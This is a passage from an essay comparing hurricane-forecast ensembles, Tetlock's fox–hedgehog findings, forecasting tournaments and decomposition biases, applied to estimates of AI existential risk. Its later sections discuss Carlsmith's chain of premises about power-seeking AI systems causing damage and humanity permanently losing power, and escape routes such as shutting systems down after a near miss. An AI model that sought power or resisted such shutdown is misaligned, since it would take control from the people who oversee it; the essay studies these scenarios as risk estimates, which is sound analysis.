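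*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 forecasts with where the storms went. Every model was scored on the same set of forecasts, so none could score better because it lacked a forecast for a difficult storm. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions of Atlantic storms, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
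|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26 | 41 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| Official forecast | 31 | 49 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
| Weighted consensus (HCCA) | 31 | 53 | 87 | 118 | 162 |
| Plain average (TVCA) | 36 | 60 | 99 | 140 | 190 |
| European physics-based model | 38 | 65 | 103 | 126 | 175 |
| US physics-based global model | 46 | 79 | 129 | 221 | 362 |

Among the older methods, the weighted consensus beat both the plain average and every individual physics-based model at every lead time. But even here, weighting isn't reliably better than plain averaging. A different weighted aid did worse than the plain average at four and five days, and over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, the plain average was slightly better than HCCA, a weighted consensus, at the longer lead times.

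The DeepMind model still beat both consensus aids up to four days ahead. Its lead was larger in the eastern Pacific, where its average track error four days ahead was 57 nautical miles, compared with 82 for HCCA and 91 for the plain average. It did less well against them on intensity. It usually beat the consensus aids in the Atlantic, but HCCA beat it at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

These results show that a combination of many good models can perform worse than one model of a new kind. The older models came from different developers but shared a general approach, so averaging them could not provide what a model using a different approach had learned.

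Nobody could have relied on this in advance. The National Hurricane Center's *What the Models Are Telling Us* warns that the best track model often changes from season to season. According to Norcross, in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, forecasters didn't know how much weight to give DeepMind's forecasts for most of 2025 because the model had no track record. By the end of the season they had well over a hundred Atlantic forecasts to judge it by, but these came from only about a dozen storms, and successive forecasts of one storm are not independent tests.

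### The 2026 season

DeepMind's model did well again in 2026, with the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled these figures, which Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

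HCCA performed best on intensity. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, does not list the DeepMind model among HCCA's members. If that was still true in September, a combination of older models was more accurate than the DeepMind model on intensity, though much less accurate on track.

Franklin's figures are preliminary, and the Center published its full report on 2025 only in March 2026. The Atlantic season was also a small sample, with ten named storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The eastern Pacific provided more evidence, with 20 named storms (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026).

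A group of established models can be wrong together, as happened with the storm Isaias, which struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October. The European and American physics-based ensembles both predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Their track errors were more than double the five-year average (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and the European and American AI ensembles also did much better than the physics-based ones from the same organisations.

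Averaging the two physics-based ensembles would still have put the landfall too far west. The AI models helped because they were wrong in different ways, as Bates and Granger's condition requires. One storm isn't enough to establish how often this happens. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the traditional models did better in some other cases.

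### Whether to keep the older models

If one model is clearly the best, forecasters could use it alone. Bates and Granger's condition gives a rough way to decide. For two-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, the DeepMind model's average error was 69% of the plain consensus's. If we treat these averages as error sizes, forecasters should still give the consensus some weight as long as the correlation between its errors and DeepMind's is below about 0.69.

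Hogsett considers the two kinds of model highly complementary because their different methods produce different types of error. That makes a fairly low correlation between their errors plausible, though he doesn't give a figure. A 50:50 average would be much harder to justify, because it would beat the DeepMind model alone only if the correlation were below about 0.3. Unless the errors were negatively correlated, the formula would give the DeepMind model at least two-thirds of the weight.

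By June 2026, the Center had taken the simpler course of adding the DeepMind model to its plain averages for track and intensity. The track average has six members, so the new model gets one-sixth of the weight when all six are available. This should improve the average if the model stays as accurate as it was in 2025. Equal weighting gives up much of the possible gain, but it also limits the damage if the new model has a bad season.

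A new kind of model can also do one task well and another badly. In 2025, the European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. It severely underestimated how strong storms would become. The weights above assume unbiased forecasts, so a forecaster would have to correct this bias before including the model in an intensity average. The developers added a correction in August 2026, and in tests on the 2025 storms it cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size.

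## Do people who draw on many frameworks forecast better?

Much as a hurricane forecaster can average two models, someone who knows several theories of politics can ask what each implies before making a forecast. Karnofsky's argument for cluster thinking relies on evidence that this works. Much of that evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about 20 years collecting experts' political forecasts and checking them against events.

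### Tetlock's experts

During the Cold War, Tetlock sat on a committee where renowned experts made confident predictions about Soviet and American policy. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), many of these predictions flatly contradicted one another, and counterarguments did not change the experts' minds. Tetlock decided to measure how accurate such predictions were, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

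Tetlock recruited 284 experts from universities, government and think tanks, with an average of more than 12 years of experience. He asked them, for example, whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Most questions looked one to five years ahead. The experts were wary of having their records known, so he promised them anonymity.

Sources differ on how many forecasts he collected for the project. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* reports 82,361 probability estimates, while *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000 predictions and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives some 28,000. These are probably different ways of counting the same data. A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert gave a probability for each, so 82,361 probabilities would amount to about 27,500 answered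 questions.

A review on Jason Collins's blog, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains the procedure. Tetlock might ask an expert whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert would divide ten points among the three outcomes, and Tetlock would read each point as a 10% probability.

He scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. An expert is well calibrated if things happen about as often as she predicts, so that those she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. She discriminates well if she gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster needs both, because if each outcome occurs a third of the time, someone who always answers "one in three" is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which outcome will happen.

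### The fox–hedgehog scale

Tetlock looked for traits that separated the accurate experts from the rest. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-wing or right-wing views made no significant difference. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Accuracy correlated most strongly with style of thinking, which he described using terms from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere, while foxes "know many little things" and improvise an explanation for each case.

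Tetlock placed the experts on this scale using a 13-item questionnaire. He weighted the items using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists all 13 items and converts his weights to points. Disagreeing with a statement scores the same number of points as agreeing with it, but with the opposite sign.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Points for agreeing |
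|---|---|
| I am more of a fox than a hedgehog, in Berlin's sense | +7 |
| I am eager to hear other opinions even after making up my mind | +5 |
| In most conflicts I can see how both sides could be right | +5 |
| Politics is more like a cloud than a clock | +4 |
| I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently | −4 |
| We are closer than many think to simple explanations of politics | −5 |
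| I dislike questions that have many possible answers | −6 |

Total scores run from −54, for the purest hedgehog, to +54, for the purest fox.

### How large the difference was

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a second Overcoming Bias post, compares the groups with random guessing and several statistical rules on a combined score, where the average expert scores 0 and higher is better.

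| Forecaster or rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the past | −0.045 to −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Continuing each case's recent trend | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Formal time-series models | 0.070 |

The formal models calculated each variable from its own past values and those of related variables. On average they explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 20% for the best foxes and less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. So one good method, applied mechanically, did better than either style of human thinking. But such models need a long series of past values, which exists for variables like economic growth.

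The experts in the book beat random guessing, though only just, and they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. People often cite the book for a stronger claim, that experts do no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book did not show this. The economist Bryan Caplan has also argued that the comparison makes random guessing look better than it is, because the questions were hard and offered only sensible answers, so nobody could lose points for an absurd forecast such as growth of a million per cent.

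Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. Hedgehogs with extreme political views did especially badly.

### A group of hedgehogs in one head

Tetlock thinks foxes forecast better because they weigh conflicting considerations and end up with something like an average of them. One result in the book fits this well. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of the individual hedgehogs, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat only about 70% of the foxes. Yet the two averages were about equally accurate.

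This follows from the arithmetic of squared errors. Suppose that three hedgehogs put the chance of a coup at 10%, 60% and 95%, three foxes put it at 50%, 55% and 60%, and the coup happens. Each group's average forecast is 55%, which has a squared error of about 0.20. The foxes' individual errors also average about 0.20, but the hedgehogs' average 0.32. Averaging helps the hedgehogs more because they disagree more. The foxes disagree less, perhaps because each has already done some averaging.

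If that is right, people who judge AI risk don't each need to draw on many frameworks. A group of specialists, each committed to a different framing, could do about as well once someone averaged their estimates. Averaging would help little if their framings were really the same.

Foxes also learned faster. When an outcome surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, some of whom moved in the wrong direction.

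But there is also evidence against the explanation. Suppose an analyst is 70% confident in her theory, and thinks a coup is 90% likely if the theory is right and 20% likely if it is wrong. She should put the chance of a coup at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, which is 69%. When Tetlock broke down the experts' forecasts, he found that both foxes and hedgehogs nearly always gave the equivalent of 90%, as if their own view were certain to be right. If foxes average, they seem to do it while forming a view, and then ignore the chance that the view is wrong.

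### When more possibilities make forecasts worse

In one exercise, Tetlock asked some of the experts directly whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. He then divided the question into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. Each scenario seemed plausible once the experts had imagined it, and their probabilities now added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

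Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% did not restore the foxes' accuracy, which fell to the hedgehogs' level. The hedgehogs' accuracy didn't change, because they dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they judge threats to humanity one at a time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes answering questions about the chance of human extinction from different causes. Partway through, he realised that his answers were going to add up to more than 100%, and he had to lower them all to make room for the remaining disasters. He noticed only because he was writing down numbers, so someone who reads several threat models in turn and finds each one fairly convincing may not notice the problem.

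### What the scale leaves out

The questionnaire measures openness to other opinions, comfort with ambiguity and doubt about grand explanations, not how many theories an expert used for a given forecast. A person could score as a fox and still use one rough rule, or score as a hedgehog and use four models because her job required it. Tetlock writes in the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, that "What experts think matters far less than how they think," which is a claim about temperament and habits more than about method.

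The finding is also a correlation. Tetlock could not randomly assign people to be foxes, so something else that foxes have in common may explain their accuracy. Caution is the obvious candidate, since hedgehogs make more extreme forecasts and an extreme forecast is penalized more heavily when it is wrong. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because it would improve calibration without improving discrimination.

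We know even less about forecasts for the distant future. For a small side project in 1988 and 1997, experts forecast events up to 25 years away, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts when the last ones came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. The 1997 questionnaire measured two opinions about world politics but not thinking style, so we can't tell from it whether foxes keep their advantage over decades.

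### The case for hedgehogs

Many of the hedgehogs in the study explained their poor results by saying that they had nearly been right, that they had been right to err on the side of safety, or that they would be proved right in the long run. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and prudent mistakes, but the gap didn't close. Most of the hedgehogs can't be proved right in the long run either, because they held opposing theories and few of these could be right.

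The economist John Cochrane offered a better defence of hedgehogs in a 2011 exchange about the book in the online magazine Cato Unbound. His essay, *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, distinguishes unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will fall next quarter, from conditional ones, such as how much a given tax rise would reduce people's working hours. Cochrane thinks nobody is good at the first kind because too many unpredictable shocks intervene. Economists spend most of their time on the second kind, and he thinks one well-understood tool, such as supply and demand, serves them better than a mixture of perspectives.

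Cochrane's example is the economist Milton Friedman, who in 1968 used a single line of reasoning to argue that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Friedman was right when many economists with bigger models and more statistics were wrong. The example is good, but Cochrane picked it knowing how it turned out, and he doesn't count the hedgehogs whose simple principles failed.

In reply, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a test in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* [sic]. Researchers would collect conditional forecasts from both kinds of thinker and score only those whose conditions came true. If a quarter of the conditions came true, however, they would need four times as many forecasts to have the same number to score, and Tetlock's study was already enormous. Hanson found it a little suspicious that neither Cochrane nor another contributor, Bruce Bueno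 de Mesquita, offered to take part in such a test.

Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner agreed that Cochrane's idea deserved a test but doubted that it was true. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, they pointed out that a forecaster can always claim that the government never adopted exactly the policy she had in mind. They also had no evidence that experts predict policies better or worse than they predict the results. And people's probability estimates get less accurate as they combine more events, which suggests that complicated conditional forecasts would be even harder.

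They thought a different defence of hedgehogs was more plausible, which is that when something very surprising happens, one of them has usually predicted it. Hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether their correct predictions justify these depends on how bad it would be to miss such an event. This is a serious point for alignment risk, because a forecaster who gives every alarming theory a low probability may have an excellent average score and still fail to warn anyone about the one disaster that matters.

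Bueno de Mesquita suggested combining the styles. His method collects detailed knowledge from country specialists, who are often foxes, and feeds it into a single game-theoretic model. Gardner and Tetlock asked whether the model could beat a plain average of the same specialists' forecasts. Beating most of the specialists individually would prove little, since the average often does that too.

Hardly any published judgments about alignment are unconditional forecasts. Researchers mostly ask what would happen if developers trained a system in a certain way, or if overseers could not check its work. If Cochrane is right about conditional questions, understanding one mechanism deeply could help more with these judgments than Tetlock's results suggest. Nobody has run Hanson's test on a large scale, so the question remains open.

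### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events, most of which would be settled within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Unlike the earlier study, the project included experiments. It randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team.

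*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of these forecasters over two years and 199 questions. It used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible score is 2. The volunteers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every answer equal odds.

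The table gives the correlation between each factor and a forecaster's Brier score, adjusted for how hard the questions were. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means that higher values of the factor go with better forecasts.

| Factor | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Intelligence tests, combined | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge tests, combined | −0.22 |
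| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox or a hedgehog | Not significant |

The last two rows are the closest the project came to retesting Tetlock's claim, and they give it little support: the fox advantage did not clearly reappear in this large new group. Actively open-minded thinking means judging evidence without favouring what one already believes. Its correlation of −0.10 would account for about 1% of the differences in accuracy, compared with 9% for teamwork. The fox–hedgehog rating relied on one self-report question, so it is a much weaker measure than the 13-item scale. The volunteers were also unusually open-minded, and a trait's effect is hard to detect when nearly everyone in the sample has it.

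The results for training and teamwork are better evidence of cause and effect because the project assigned both at random. Kokotajlo reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, and that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues put both benefits at roughly 10%. The training covered several habits at once, including averaging multiple estimates, using comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) and watching for common biases. In later training, forecasters were asked to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts.

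Teams exchanged articles, argued about evidence and criticised one another's reasons. Some of the benefit probably came from seeing a problem in a new way, but some came from learning facts and from working harder in a group. The experiment didn't measure these effects separately.

The largest gain came from how the project combined forecasts statistically. It gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then moved the combined probability further from 50%, on the theory that each person held only part of the available information. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit this with a 35% improvement over a plain average. However, an expert Kokotajlo interviewed said that later data made the success of moving the probability further from 50% look like luck.

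Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, so most of their success was skill. Tetlock describes the typical superforecaster as "dragonfly-eyed", able to take in many views and merge them into one, as the fox does. But Kokotajlo found it hard to tell how much of this description came from data and how much from interviews, and the project published no effect size for merging views. The superforecasters were also more intelligent, better informed and more diligent than other people, and any of these could explain their record.

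### Averaging one person's estimates

A more direct test is to have one person make two estimates from different assumptions and then average them. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig did this in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), in which volunteers guessed the dates of historical events. Some then guessed again without help. Others had to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was too early or too late, and give a second answer from this new perspective. Herzog and Hertwig call this method dialectical bootstrapping.

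Averaging a person's two answers was about 4% more accurate than using the first answer alone if the person had questioned their assumptions, but it made almost no difference if they had simply guessed again. Averaging one's own answer with a stranger's worked better than averaging two of one's own.

A second answer can be much less accurate than the first and still improve the average. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone first guesses 1820, then 1760. The second guess is twice as far off, but the average is 1790, which halves her original error. In general, the average beats the first answer if the second errs less in the same direction, or errs in the opposite direction by less than three times as much. If the second answer errs further in the same direction, the average is worse than the first answer.

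This experiment gives stronger support to the idea behind using several framings than the fox–hedgehog scale does, because the researchers changed how people thought and measured the result. However, the gain was small, and the questions had known answers. The experiment also suggests that one person who works through three framings will gain less than three people who each work through one, because anything she has misunderstood will affect all her estimates.

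### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers forecast disasters. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results.

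| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Which estimate a reader accepts depends on whether they trust specialists or the best general forecasters more, and neither group has a track record of forecasting extinctions.

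The tournament also included questions about the near future, partly so that researchers could see which group was more accurate. In September 2025, the Institute published scores for the questions settled by then. Four of these were about AI. Three were about how well the best system would do by mid-2025 on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one did in July 2025.

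| Question | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast AI was improving. If they amount to a single test of forecasting that pace, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

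Averaging the groups' forecasts would not have helped. It would have given the Olympiad result a probability of about 5%, which is better than the superforecasters' figure but worse than the experts'. The errors were all in the same direction, as they were when the established hurricane models put Isaias too far west.

The superforecasters may have relied on comparison classes, the habit that had served them best. Comparison classes work well when the future resembles the past, but few past technologies had improved as quickly as AI did after 2022. Kokotajlo had warned in 2019 that the project's lessons might not fully apply to advanced AI, because its evidence came mainly from short-term forecasts of political events. The specialists knew more about what was driving AI progress, and on these questions that knowledge apparently helped more than general forecasting skill.

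The four questions don't show whether the experts are right about extinction. Faster progress brings dangerous abilities closer, but extinction also depends on what AI systems try to do and whether people can stop them, which the questions didn't test. Across all the settled questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Institute also found no clear relationship between people's short-run accuracy and how much existential risk they expected.

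## How far does an AI risk estimate depend on how the problem is divided?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability of extinction directly. Many other estimates of AI risk come from dividing the path to catastrophe into parts and combining their probabilities, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. If someone's beliefs are consistent, every correct way of dividing an event will give the same answer. But few people's beliefs are that consistent, and psychologists have measured how much the division changes the probabilities people give.

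### How the list of possibilities affects judgment

In the classic experiment, published in *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The branches included battery, fuel and ignition problems, and the last was "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

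In an experiment on why a car might fail to start, people who saw a full fault tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without three of its main branches. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. Car mechanics made much the same mistake. People who judge AI risk from a list of threat models probably also give too little probability to threats that aren't on it.

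Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related bias in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). People seem to start by dividing the probability evenly among the categories they see, and then adjust too little. Suppose a forecaster has to assign probabilities to unemployment being below 4%, between 4% and 5%, or above 5%. An even split gives the top range 33%. If someone divides the top range into three, an even split over the five categories gives those three 60% in total. In their five studies, people's answers leaned towards the even split. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

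The bias toward splitting probability evenly among the listed categories affects lists and chains in opposite ways. A longer list of ways for a catastrophe to happen tends to raise its total probability, as it did when Tetlock's experts considered detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada. In a chain, each premise has only two categories, true and false, so an even split gives it a 50% probability, and every extra premise halves the final estimate.

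### When dividing a question helps

Dividing a question can also make the answer more accurate. To estimate how many haircuts Londoners buy in a year, most people would do better to multiply the population by the number of haircuts per person than to guess the total. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested this method in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), with 280 people and ten problems. It improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made estimates worse.

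In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), H. V. Ravinder, Don Kleinmuntz and James Dyer analysed how random errors in judging the parts of a problem affect the final probability estimate. They found that dividing the problem can make the estimate more reliable if people can judge the parts accurately enough.

When the estimates in a chain are multiplied together, their random errors partly cancel but their shared errors compound. If someone's estimates for six premises are each typically off by 20% of their value, in random directions, their product will typically be off by about 50%. If all six are 20% too low, the product will be about a quarter of what it should be. So the benefit of a long chain, like that of an ensemble of models, depends on how correlated the errors in its parts are.

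### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks whether AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science and persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Probability of all premises so far |
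|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
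| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 reduce the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought that developers might remove most power-seeking by training hard against it, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than the defeat of humanity.

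He also warned readers not to rely much on the numbers. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and high guesses for every premise gave about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not say there which premises he had changed.

Carlsmith saw three problems with the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the result. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, since someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treated 5% as a lower bound, but said he would add only a percentage point or two for such cases.

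As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. But he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, and he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter.

### What twelve reviewers made of the premises

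Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, collected reviews of his report. The overall estimates of 12 reviewers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, mainly because he put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%.

Such large differences don't require an extreme answer to any one premise. The table compares Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher and one of the more optimistic reviewers, with Kokotajlo, one of the most pessimistic.

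| Premise | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 30% | 77% | 2.6 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 1.3 |
| Product | 0.4% | 44% | more than 100 |

Kokotajlo's figure for each premise is at most five times Garfinkel's, but the product of his six figures is over 100 times as large because he is more pessimistic on every premise. If their disagreements had gone in different directions, they would have partly cancelled out. This suggests that they disagree about something more general that affects several premises at once, such as how well people will respond to danger.

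Reviewers could give an overall estimate that differed from the product of their probabilities for the six premises. Nine reviewers gave all six probabilities, and eight of them gave an overall estimate within one percentage point of the product. The ninth, Kokotajlo, put the overall risk at 65%, although his product was 44%. He worried that a chain of stages gives misleadingly low answers, and he gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself. The others may have judged the total separately and found that it matched, but most of them probably just multiplied. If so, their answer came entirely from the chain, and they had no second estimate to check it against.

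Not everyone accepted the division. One anonymous reviewer gave no figure for premise 3, and another wanted a simpler structure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, used Carlsmith's three-premise version instead. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and said that even this seemed a bit too low.

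### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives Yudkowsky's three explanations for it: people don't update enough on the earlier stages, give middling probabilities to everything, and overlook other ways to reach the same result. These explanations closely match Carlsmith's three dangers.

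Failing to update each probability on the earlier failures can have a large effect. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. But suppose each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing if governments are competent and a 90% chance if they are incompetent, and the two cases are equally likely. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is now 36.5%. The correct probabilities to multiply are 50% for the first failure, 82% for the second given the first, and 89% for the third given the first two. Someone who answers "about 50%" each time will underestimate the risk by a factor of almost three.

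Middling probabilities also make the result depend on the number of stages. Soares notes that someone who gives every stage 50% gets 12.5% with three stages and about 1.5% with six, whatever the subject. He suspected that this effect explained much of Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith gave premises 2 and 6 probabilities well above 50%, so he wasn't following the pattern mechanically. But a modest change to every premise would change the result a lot. His six premises have a geometric mean of 61%, which gives a risk of about 5%, while six premises at 71% would give about 13%.

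Harms raised the fallacy against a more recent estimate by a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger listed five ways to escape catastrophe, and for each one gave the chance that it would work if the earlier ones had not:

- People never build superintelligent AI agents (10%).
- Ordinary training turns out to be enough to make them safe (70%).
- Researchers develop better alignment methods that work (70%).
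- People see a near miss and shut the dangerous systems down (60%).
- The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and replied that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier escapes had failed. He also argued that people can make the opposite mistake by forgetting to multiply the probabilities of all the steps an argument needs.

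Harms was not persuaded, arguing that if ordinary training and the best researchers have both failed, the problem is probably harder than it first seemed, and people may also find it harder to recognise a near miss. Harms also listed routes that the chain leaves out, including a single rogue system among many safe ones and a gradual loss of human influence. These objections show how sensitive the risk estimate is, though they don't establish the right figure. Lowering the probability of each of the three middle escapes to 50% would raise the risk from 2.6% to 9%.

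Carlsmith accepts that chains can mislead, but he thinks some events do require many things to happen. In his replies, published with Soares's comments, he gives the example of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, where anyone estimating the probability should multiply. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument into exactly as many separate claims as it contains. If a common cause links several premises, it should become a premise itself. He also argues that a short argument can hide how many assumptions it makes, and that an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that AI of this kind will arrive, that alignment will be a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it.

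### Turning the chain round

Soares also feared that Carlsmith's result depended on "his choice of which side gets the conjunctions", an objection that shortening the chain doesn't answer. A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies Carlsmith's argument as conjunctive, because all six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to occur. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause it. Survival is then the conjunctive outcome, because people have to avoid all of them.

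Soares argued that the same cautious, middling probabilities can make catastrophe look unlikely when catastrophe is framed as requiring several conditions, and likely when survival is framed that way. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers.

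Carlsmith wrote positive versions of his own argument, in which he estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 95%. But in those versions humanity still survives if any one premise is false, so someone who assigned 50% to each premise would find survival very likely.

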